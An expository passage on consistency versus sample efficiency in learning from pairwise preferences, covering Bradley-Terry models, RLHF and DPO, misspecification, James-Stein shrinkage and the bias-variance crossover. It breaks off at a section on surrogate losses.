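# Consistency versus sample efficiency in learning from pairwise preferences

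## Estimators, pairwise comparisons and how models are trained on them

Learning from pairwise preferences means inferring how good each of a set of alternatives is from judgments about which of two is better. Psychologists developed the approach early in the twentieth century, and it later spread to sports rankings and recommendation systems. It is now also a standard part of training language models. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and a training procedure then adjusts the model to make responses like that one more likely. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find such choices far easier than giving a calibrated score.

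However, a single choice carries little information, and labels are limited. Even with unlimited labels, some training procedures would never quite reach the right answer, but with the labels available they may get closer to it than procedures that would. One pair of responses is enough to introduce the statistical terms for this problem.

### Estimating one preference

Suppose *n* people each say whether response A is better than response B, and *k* of them say yes. Each answer is independent and has probability *p* of being yes. The quantity to learn, called the target, is how much better A is than B. A convenient scale for it is the log-odds, $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 60% of people prefer A, then $\theta \approx 0.405$.

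An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the target. The obvious rule replaces *p* with the observed share *k/n*, which gives $\hat\theta = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed labels most probable.

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average guess, over imagined repetitions of the survey, and the target. Its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their own average. For $\hat\theta$ the variance is roughly $\frac{1}{np(1-p)}$, an instance of the large-sample formula in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes. When opinion divides almost evenly this comes to about 4/*n*. With *p* = 0.6 and 25 labels, the typical error is about 0.41, as large as the gap itself. With 400 labels it is 0.10. The bias is much smaller, about 0.017 at 25 labels, and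 it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. (These figures leave out unanimous samples, where the formula gives an infinite estimate. About 9% of samples of five are unanimous, and practically no samples of 25.)

An estimator is consistent for a target if the probability of missing that target by more than any fixed margin falls to zero as *n* grows. The share *k/n* converges to *p* by the law of large numbers, so $\hat\theta$ is consistent for $\theta$. It is also slightly biased at every finite *n*, so a biased estimator can still be consistent. A rule that always reports half of $\hat\theta$ is inconsistent, because it converges to 0.20 instead of 0.405 and more labels will not correct the error. However, its estimates have half the standard deviation of $\hat\theta$. Since mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, the halved rule is not obviously worse when labels are few.

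The rate of convergence is how fast the error shrinks as the number of labels $n$ grows. For $\hat\theta$ the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Sample efficiency is how small an error an estimator reaches with a given number of labels. Consistency alone guarantees nothing about the error at any particular $n$. For example, a rule that discards every second label is still consistent and still converges at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, but it needs twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

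### The Bradley-Terry model

Real preference data cover many prompts and many responses, and most pairs of responses never meet. Something has to carry information from one comparison to another. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, its reward *r(x, y)*, and sets

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

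The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. In the running example, $\theta$ is the reward gap between A and B.

Bradley-Terry assumes more than a stable ranking, because it also ties the strengths of different preferences together. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, they must then prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, because the log-odds add up along the chain.

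The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. Statisticians therefore impose a convention, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) studies how the choice of convention affects the estimates. For language models, leaving the constant undetermined does no harm, and one of the main training methods makes use of the fact that it cancels.

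### Two-stage training

Researchers in this field call a language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. The reference policy produces pairs of responses, and annotators label them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then proceeds in two stages. In the first, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Its parameters minimise the logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model. In the second stage the policy changes so as to maximise

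$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalises moving away from the reference policy, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy close to the data the reward model was trained on. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises the objective. It must generate new responses throughout, which makes this stage computationally demanding and hard to tune.

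### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective. Putting both terms under one average turns it into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is positive, but it does not sum to one over all responses and so is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

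$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r) + \beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each 50%, and the reward gap is 0.405 as before. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy answers A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it answers A 98% of the time.

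As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response. The trick is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the induced reward of the policy (many papers call it the implicit reward): the reward for which that policy is optimal. The second term is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Subtracting the reward of B from that of A therefore cancels *Z(x)* and leaves the induced reward difference,

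$$h(A,B;\pi) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}.$$

A computer can evaluate *h* from four probabilities. With *h* in place of the reward gap, the logistic loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(h(y_w,y_l;\pi)\big).$$

For a single pair of responses, minimising this loss sets *h* equal to $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, the estimate from the running example. DPO is thus the same maximum likelihood estimation in different variables. Training on a labelled pair pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other's. Both responses can still lose probability, as long as the preferred one loses proportionally less. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-h)$, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov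 and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate.

They also prove that the change of variables excludes nothing, because in every set of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one is the induced reward of some policy. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress that this assumption is far from practice, since a network has many fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs.

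### When maximum likelihood is consistent

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) states that, with one shared reward, maximum likelihood is a consistent estimator of the optimal policy "under mild assumptions". Much of the later dispute concerns which of those assumptions fails.

The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. Pukdee and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this: the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently given the prompt. One can check this from how the data were produced. Pairs in which someone edited the worse response to produce the better one violate the condition, so the Bradley-Terry model may not hold for them.

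The true reward must also lie within the set that training searches. For two-stage training, that set consists of the functions the reward model can express. For DPO, it consists of the rewards induced by the policies the network can express, so a true reward can satisfy the condition for one method but not the other, even with the same data. The optimiser must also find the global minimum, which theorems usually assume.

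Finally, comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through a chain. If two groups of responses aren't linked, the data can't be used to estimate the gap in reward between them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove consistency for the rewards of all items at once, as the number of items grows, under very general patterns of comparison. When pairs are chosen at random, it is enough for every pair's probability of being compared to exceed, by a logarithmic factor, the threshold at which a random graph becomes connected. For 1,000 items, that threshold alone is an average of about seven comparison partners per item. Confidence intervals also require the errors to approach a normal distribution, which the review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes as much harder to establish for irregular patterns of comparison.

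In language-model data, a given response often appears in just one comparison, so what the model learns from one comparison can inform others only through the network's shared parameters. The measure of connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues propose covers this case. It compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the pairs in the data with how much they differ on the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is low if two candidates can agree on the data and still disagree at test time. In their bound, the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity. Large reward gaps also help, because a moderate error then rarely changes which response ranks higher.

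In one experiment, four simple reward models were each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, then tested on the same prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. The same number of labels can evidently produce quite different accuracy, although the best model had the advantage of being trained on UltraFeedback itself.

### What maximum likelihood converges to when the model is wrong

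Misspecification means that the true process behind the data lies outside the set of models under consideration. Maximum likelihood still converges in that case, but to the model in the set that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. This is because it picks the model *f* with the highest average log-likelihood. As data accumulate, that average approaches its expected value under the true distribution *g*, which equals a constant minus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\|f)$. The econometrician Halbert White gave the rigorous conditions in 1982, the main one being that there is a single closest model. The estimate still tightens around this limit at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, so a large dataset can yield a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

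For comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues show that the limit is "closest" in the sense that it minimises the KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove the counterpart for DPO, where the search runs over the rewards induced by the policy class. In both cases the limit depends on which pairs were chosen for labelling, even with infinitely many labels.

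Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7, and A to C with probability 0.6. The first two probabilities would require the third to be 0.778 under Bradley-Terry, so the model cannot fit all three. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities converge to about 0.53, 0.63 and 0.67 respectively. All three are wrong, but each still favors the option that the majority prefers. If comparisons of A with B are very rare, the other two pairs almost entirely determine the fit, which then predicts that A beats B only 39% of the time. Maximum likelihood therefore ranks B above A in the limit, even though a majority prefers A.

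Pukdee and colleagues also observed this convergence in a simulation. They trained the same network on labels from a Bradley-Terry process and on labels from a distorted process with the same closest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward approached the same limit in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 for the Bradley-Terry labels and 0.066 for the distorted ones. More data reduced both errors, but it cannot remove the excess error in the distorted case, because that error comes from the model.

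The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's monograph on the subject, notes that one can redefine consistency for such cases to require only convergence to the best approximation. Maximum likelihood is still consistent here under that definition. A claim of consistency therefore means little unless it specifies what the estimator should converge to.

### Three targets

Papers on preference learning use at least three targets, one of which is ordering each pair correctly. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) formalise this target for DPO as contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the sign of *h* agrees with the annotator. They show that the logistic loss is consistent for this target if the predictor can assign any number to any pair. A reward function cannot do this, as the example with A, B and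 C showed. The target also measures change relative to the reference policy. If the annotator prefers A, and training raises the share of A answers from 10% to 15%, with B otherwise, the pair counts as correctly ordered even though the model still answers B 85% of the time.

Another target is the policy that is optimal for average reward. When user types have different reward functions, Shirali and colleagues replace *r* in the KL-regularised objective with the mean of those functions, weighted by each type's share of the population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also judges training methods by average utility, but cautions that a high average is not enough for a varied population.

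The remaining target is win rate, the probability that a response from the policy beats a response from some fixed competitor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that it is the only legitimate one. They require that an evaluation rise with the preference probability when there is one prompt and one response on each side, and that it weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Only win rate meets both requirements, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. The argument depends on the premise that an evaluation should rest only on the comparison data. Average reward violates that premise when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, but someone who cares how strongly people feel may think the premise too narrow.

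If everyone shares one reward and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the targets largely agree on which responses are better. Otherwise they can conflict. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, but 70% give A a reward 2 higher than B and 30% give B a reward 6 higher than A. Across the population, A wins 62% of comparisons, so the correct order puts A first, and the policy with the highest win rate always answers A. But B's average reward is 0.4 higher. With unlimited labels from this population, DPO with an unrestricted policy converges to *h* = 0.48 in favour of A. DPO is therefore consistent for the order of the pair but not for the policy optimal for average reward.

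Ordering the answers correctly does not determine the win rate either. The policy that answers A 15% of the time has a win rate of 50.6% against the reference policy, which answers A 10% of the time, counting ties as half. Always answering A would give 60.6%. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that lowering the DPO loss need not raise the win rate.

### Two meanings of "exact" and "approximate"

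The literature uses "exact" and "approximate" for two unrelated distinctions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) use them to distinguish whether there is error in minimising a given objective. Exact optimisation assumes infinite preference data and a perfect optimiser, so any remaining difference between two methods must come from what their models can express. Approximate optimisation uses a finite sample, so sample efficiency also matters.

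*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls its loss exact because, in the limit of many samples, minimising it improves the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the KL-regularised objective, whatever the form of the network. Maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. According to the paper's analysis, DPO minimises the divergence with the arguments swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\|\pi)$. Both are zero at $\pi = \pi_r$, so the difference matters only when the network cannot represent $\pi_r$. In that case, the first divergence favours concentrating probability on the most probable kinds of response, and the second favours spreading it across all of them.

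Shirali and colleagues also use "approximate" in this sense, for a corrected version of DPO whose minimiser is close to the policy optimal for average reward but generally not equal to it. Shi and colleagues would count using a perfect optimiser to fit this corrected loss to unlimited comparisons as exact optimisation, but the result would still only approximate the target policy.

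## General statistical theory: when a biased estimator beats a consistent one

An estimator that converges to slightly the wrong value can still be the better choice if its guesses scatter less. Mean squared error puts both faults on one scale. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate, $\theta$ the target and $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]$ the average guess. Splitting the error into $(\hat\theta-\mu) + (\mu-\theta)$, squaring it and averaging gives

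$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\mu)^2\big] + 2(\mu-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta-\mu] + (\mu-\theta)^2.$$

The middle term is zero, because an estimate deviates from its own average by zero on average. The variance and the squared bias remain.

### The crossover

Take two estimators of the same reward gap. One has variance *v/n* and a bias *b* that stays the same however many labels *n* there are. The other is consistent and has negligible bias, but its variance is *kv/n*, with *k* greater than 1. It needs *k* times as many labels to reach the same variance, as it would if it could use only one label in every *k*. The biased estimator has the smaller mean squared error when

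$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n} < \frac{kv}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n < \frac{(k-1)\,v}{b^2}.$$

For a log-odds near an even preference, *v* is about 4. With *k* = 4, the crossover comes at 300 labels if *b* = 0.2 (about 5 percentage points on the probability scale) and at 4,800 if *b* = 0.05 (about 1.25 points). The typical errors (root mean squared errors) are as follows.

| Labels | Consistent, *k* = 4 | Biased, *b* = 0.2 | Biased, *b* = 0.05 |
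|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 4,800 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With few labels, the biased estimator can cut the mean squared error by at most a factor of *k*. Past the crossover, the ratio of its mean squared error to the consistent estimator's grows without limit as labels are added, and it is already 7.75 at ten times the crossover number of labels.

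The rule that reports half of the estimated log-odds fits this pattern with *k* = 4, since halving an estimate quarters its variance. Whether halving improves accuracy at a given number of labels depends on the true log-odds, which is the quantity being estimated. If 60% of people prefer A, the true log-odds is 0.405, and halving improves accuracy up to about 76 labels. If the true log-odds is 1, halving helps only up to about 15 labels, and if the true log-odds is zero, halving always helps.

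The formula also assumes that the bias is fixed and that both variances fall like $1/n$. If the bias falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, squared bias and variance shrink at the same rate, so the better estimator stays better as $n$ grows. A consistent estimator that converges more slowly, such as the one in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which has a cube-root rate, needs more data to beat a biased one.

### Shrinkage in three or more dimensions

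Whether a fixed rule such as halving reduces error depends on the unknown gap. With several gaps to estimate at once, the data can determine how much to shrink the estimates. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that with three or more unknown means, the obvious method of reporting each measurement as it stands is inadmissible, meaning that some other estimator never has a higher expected total squared error and sometimes has a lower one. James and Stein (1961) gave an explicit formula for such an estimator in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*.

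Let $X = (X_1,\dots,X_m)$ be measurements of *m* unknown quantities $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)$, with independent normal errors of variance $s^2$. Reporting *X* has an expected total squared error of $ms^2$. The James-Stein estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{JS}} = \left(1 - \frac{(m-2)\,s^2}{\|X\|^2}\right)X, \qquad \|X\|^2 = X_1^2 + \dots + X_m^2.$$

To see where the formula comes from, consider multiplying every measurement by the same constant *c*. The total squared error is then $c^2ms^2 + (1-c)^2\|\theta\|^2$, which is smallest at

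$$c = 1 - \frac{ms^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + ms^2}.$$

The denominator is unknown, but it is exactly the expected value of $\|X\|^2$, because noise adds $ms^2$ to the squared length on average. James and Stein in effect substitute the observed $\|X\|^2$, with $m-2$ in place of *m*. The resulting expected error is

$$s^2\left(m - (m-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m-2+2K}\right]\right),$$

where *K* is a Poisson variable with mean $\|\theta\|^2/2s^2$. This is below $ms^2$ for every possible $\theta$ once *m* is at least 3.

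Suppose a survey collects 100 labels on each of ten pairs of responses, all with nearly even preferences, so that each estimated log-odds has variance 0.04. If the squared estimates sum to 0.8, the shrinkage multiplier is 1 − 8 × 0.04/0.8 = 0.6, and an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.3. If the true log-odds are typically about 0.2 in magnitude, equal to the standard error, shrinkage reduces the expected total squared error from 0.40 to 0.25. Matching that accuracy without shrinkage would take about 161 labels per pair. If the true log-odds are typically 0.63 in magnitude, shrinkage reduces the error by only about 6%.

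The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* describes the theorem as "a rude shock to the statistical world of 1961". Statisticians had assumed that the best method for estimating one mean was also best for many. James and Stein also cover unknown variances and certain loss functions that penalise large errors less severely, and they state without proof a version for non-normal data with finite fourth moments.

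However, the guarantee covers the total error but not the error on any single component, as Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. Suppose nine of the ten pairs have no gap and the tenth has a gap of 1.5. Shrinkage lowers the total error from 0.40 to about 0.36, but it roughly doubles the error on the tenth pair, from 0.04 to 0.08. Someone who cares about the unusual case may reasonably choose not to shrink. And when there are only one or two quantities to estimate, no estimator improves on the usual one for all true values.

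The James-Stein estimator is also consistent. As labels accumulate, $s^2$ goes to zero, and for any fixed nonzero $\theta$ the multiplier approaches 1. The theorem therefore supports accepting bias at a given sample size, which is a smaller concession than accepting an estimator that converges to the wrong value.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied a case in which the limit can be worse. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which makes a stronger assumption about the data. The comparison is close to preference learning, because fitting a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between two responses.

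In the simplest setting, both methods sort examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of *d* features. Logistic regression chooses all the weights jointly, so as to predict the labels. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs within each class, assumes that the features are independent given the class, and derives the weights from those frequencies. If two features nearly duplicate each other, it counts the same evidence twice. With unlimited data, the classification error of logistic regression is therefore no higher than that of naive Bayes, and usually lower. (The proof uses a version of logistic regression that minimises classification errors directly.)

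Logistic regression can come close to its own limit with on the order of *d* examples, and in the worst case it needs that many. Naive Bayes can need only on the order of log *d* to come close to its own limit. It estimates each frequency separately, and the chance that a given estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ falls exponentially with the number of examples. There are about 2*d* frequencies, so the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most about 2*d* times as large, and a number of examples proportional to $\log d/\epsilon^2$ is enough to keep it small.

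Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate predictions, because *d* small errors add up in the weighted sum. Ng and Jordan therefore need further conditions. For instance, it is enough if a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class and the features are independent within each class, or not too strongly dependent. The weighted sum then grows in proportion to *d* and rarely falls near zero, where a small error could flip the prediction. Under this analysis, going from 1,000 features to 2,000 doubles the number of training examples logistic regression needs but raises the number naive Bayes needs by only about 10%.

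Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, but logistic regression overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to tell whether it would have with more examples.

The main challenge came from Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*. They repeated the experiments and found the two regimes in all eight datasets with continuous features, but in only three of the seven with discrete features. They also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data matched the assumptions of the generative method (a normal-distribution counterpart of naive Bayes), that method did best at every sample size. When the data violated them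 badly, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing evidence that the generative method did better on small samples. Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no general criterion for choosing between the two kinds of method, and that the choice depends on how much confidence one has in each model.

This is a fair objection to treating two regimes as a law, but a weaker one to the theory behind them. With two features, *d* and log *d* hardly differ. Xue and Titterington also report results only for training sets with more examples than predictor variables, which leaves out many of the sizes at which naive Bayes should have its advantage. The crossover formula also accounts for both kinds of exception. The crossover never happens if the stronger assumption is true, because *b* is then zero, and it can happen below the smallest sample size tested if the assumption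 is badly false.

Later experiments support naive Bayes's faster convergence more strongly than they support a universal crossover. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to more than two classes and to the logistic loss used in practice. They then trained both classifiers on features from seven pretrained vision models, using two image datasets. Faster convergence helps little if the limit is poor enough, and although naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 settings, the crossover appeared in only eight.

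Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers on nine text-classification datasets. With one layer, every method was close to random on small samples, and only the discriminative one improved with more data. With six layers, a diffusion-based generative model did best on small samples, but the discriminative model overtook it with more data. With 12 layers, generative models again did best on small samples, but a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words, did best on large ones. Kasa and colleagues classify this model as pseudo-generative. The crossover thus depends on the size of the network as well as on the data. All the networks were trained from scratch, so the results carry over only loosely to fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

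### The problem of unknown bias

The crossover formula requires the bias *b*, which an analyst rarely knows. Subtracting a consistent estimate from the biased one gives an estimate of *b*, but Oberst and colleagues note that if the two are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. Estimating the bias is then at least as hard as estimating the target, and it requires the data that the biased estimator was supposed to save.

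The bias is somewhat easier to detect if both estimators use the same labels and the biased one is fully efficient when its assumptions hold. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is then the difference between their variances, (*k* − 1)*v/n*. At the crossover this equals *b*², so the bias is one standard error of that difference, and a test at the 5% level would detect it only about 17% of the time. In the example with *b* = 0.2, detecting the bias 80% of the time would take about 2,350 labels, although the consistent estimator is already better from 300.

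For a single quantity, no combination of a biased and an unbiased estimator is more accurate than the unbiased one at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues simulated a weighted average that gives the biased estimate less weight the further it lies from the unbiased one. With two independent estimates, each the mean of 1,000 observations of variance 1, the weighted average improved on the unbiased estimate alone up to a bias of about 0.06, roughly two standard errors. It did worst at biases between about 0.10 and 0.15, which are large enough to add error but still hard to detect.

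*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) uses as an example a study of how newspapers affect voter turnout in US presidential elections. A standard regression estimates that one more newspaper raises turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09). A method with weaker assumptions gives 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The standard regression has the smaller mean squared error if its bias is below about 0.11. The two estimates differ by 0.17, about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so the usual test does not reject the standard regression.

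Relying on that test is risky. Armstrong and colleagues compare each procedure with an oracle, a hypothetical analyst who knows a bound on the bias. Choosing by the test can produce a mean squared error 118% above the oracle's. Their adaptive estimator, which blends the two estimates smoothly, has an error never more than 44% above the oracle's. A simpler version moves the robust estimate toward the standard one by 0.64 standard errors of the difference, which gives about 0.36 here. Compared with the robust method, these estimators have a mean squared error about 40% lower if the bias is zero and 29% to 39% higher if it is very large. That is a good trade for someone who thinks small biases are likely.

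The argument about unknown bias is much weaker when an analyst is estimating many quantities. If the analyst has an unbiased and a biased estimate for each of many prompts, the typical distance between the two, after allowing for noise, indicates how large the biases are overall. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) uses a formula that gives an unbiased estimate of a shrinkage rule's total error without requiring the true values, so the analyst can use the data to tune the rule. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) gives a related guarantee for regressions with many outcomes. Imposing a restriction improves the estimates when its squared violation is below order *q/n*, the variance it removes. A Stein-type estimator that drops the restriction when the data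 contradict it is never worse than the unrestricted estimator by more than order 1/*n*. All of these methods still need some estimates centred on the right target.

### Certainty about the wrong value

An inconsistent estimator also produces misleading confidence intervals. With *b* = 0.2 and *v* = 4, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time at 100 labels, 59% at 300, 11% at 1,000 and practically never at 10,000. Even at the crossover, where the biased estimator is as accurate as the consistent one, its interval is far too narrow. An analyst who knew an upper limit on the bias could widen the interval, but the data alone do not provide that limit.

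Bias is more harmful when it reverses a ranking. In the earlier population, 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B more strongly. A pooled estimator, which fits one reward to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, converges to a gap of 0.48 in favour of A, although the average reward is 0.4 higher for B. Its bias as an estimate of the average reward gap is therefore 0.88. Against a consistent estimator with *k* = 4, the formula gives a crossover at only about 16 labels. The pooled estimator ranks B first, by luck, about 11% of the time with 25 labels and almost never with 400, so for this target the extra labels make the decision worse.

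### Choosing by held-out data

An analyst can use cross-validation to choose between biased and consistent estimators. The analyst fits each estimator on part of the data, measures how well it predicts the rest, and keeps the best. If the held-out data measure the target, this works without any theory of where the bias comes from, though noise in the held-out sample can lead to the wrong choice.

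However, held-out comparisons from the same mixed population do not measure average reward. In the example, the pooled estimate predicts that A wins 62% of comparisons, which is correct, and its average logistic loss is 0.665. A reward gap equal to the true average, 0.4 in favour of B, predicts that A wins 40% and has a loss of 0.760. Cross-validation would therefore favour the pooled estimate over the true average, and a larger validation set would make that choice more certain.

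Whether a bias correction appears to help can depend on the labels used to evaluate it, so testing it on only one dataset could mislead a developer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for language-model judges that prefer longer texts. The correction helps on a benchmark whose human labels do not favor longer texts. On a set of summaries where length has a 0.79 correlation with the human scores, the share of top summaries recovered falls from 0.52 to 0.43. On a dataset ranked by GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, recovery of the top two answers falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

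### Conditions that favour each side

In preference learning, the *n* in the crossover formula is the number of labels that inform the estimate of one quantity, which may be much smaller than the dataset. If 100,000 comparisons cover 50,000 prompts and the network shares little information between prompts, each estimate rests on about two labels. Variance then dominates, and a biased estimator is likely to be more accurate. If the network shares a great deal, variance falls as the whole dataset grows but a bias common to all prompts does not, which favors a consistent estimator more.

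The share of labels the consistent estimator can use matters just as much. With *b* = 0.2 and *v* = 4, it overtakes the biased estimator after about 11 labels if it can use 90% of them, but only after 1,900 if it can use 5%. The biased estimator should therefore do best where people mostly agree, so that *b* is small, and where the available consistent method wastes most of the data. Strong disagreement increases *b*, but it may also increase *k* if the consistent method has to discard the comparisons on which people disagree, so it is hard to predict which way disagreement moves the crossover.

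Whether a bias matters depends on what is being estimated. Halving every estimated gap between responses leaves their order unchanged, so it does no harm if the aim is to order pairs correctly, but it does a lot of harm if the aim is to learn how strongly people feel. A bias that reverses the order is harmful either way. Even a small set of labels that measures the intended target directly, such as ratings of how much each person values a response, can help distinguish a bias that shrinks gaps from one that reverses the order, if the bias is similar across many prompts.

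## Theory of the loss function: what minimising the logistic loss guarantees

If the aim is to order each pair of responses correctly, the natural loss is the number of pairs the model gets wrong. Let *u* be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one (for DPO, the induced reward difference). This count, called the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a pair when *u* is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. A small change to the model usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the count gives an optimiser little guidance. For many sets of models, finding the one with the lowest count is also computationally intractable. Training therefore minimises a surrogate, a smoother loss whose minimum ought to lie in the same place. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, is a surrogate that is convex and falls as *u* grows.

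### When a surrogate has the right minimum

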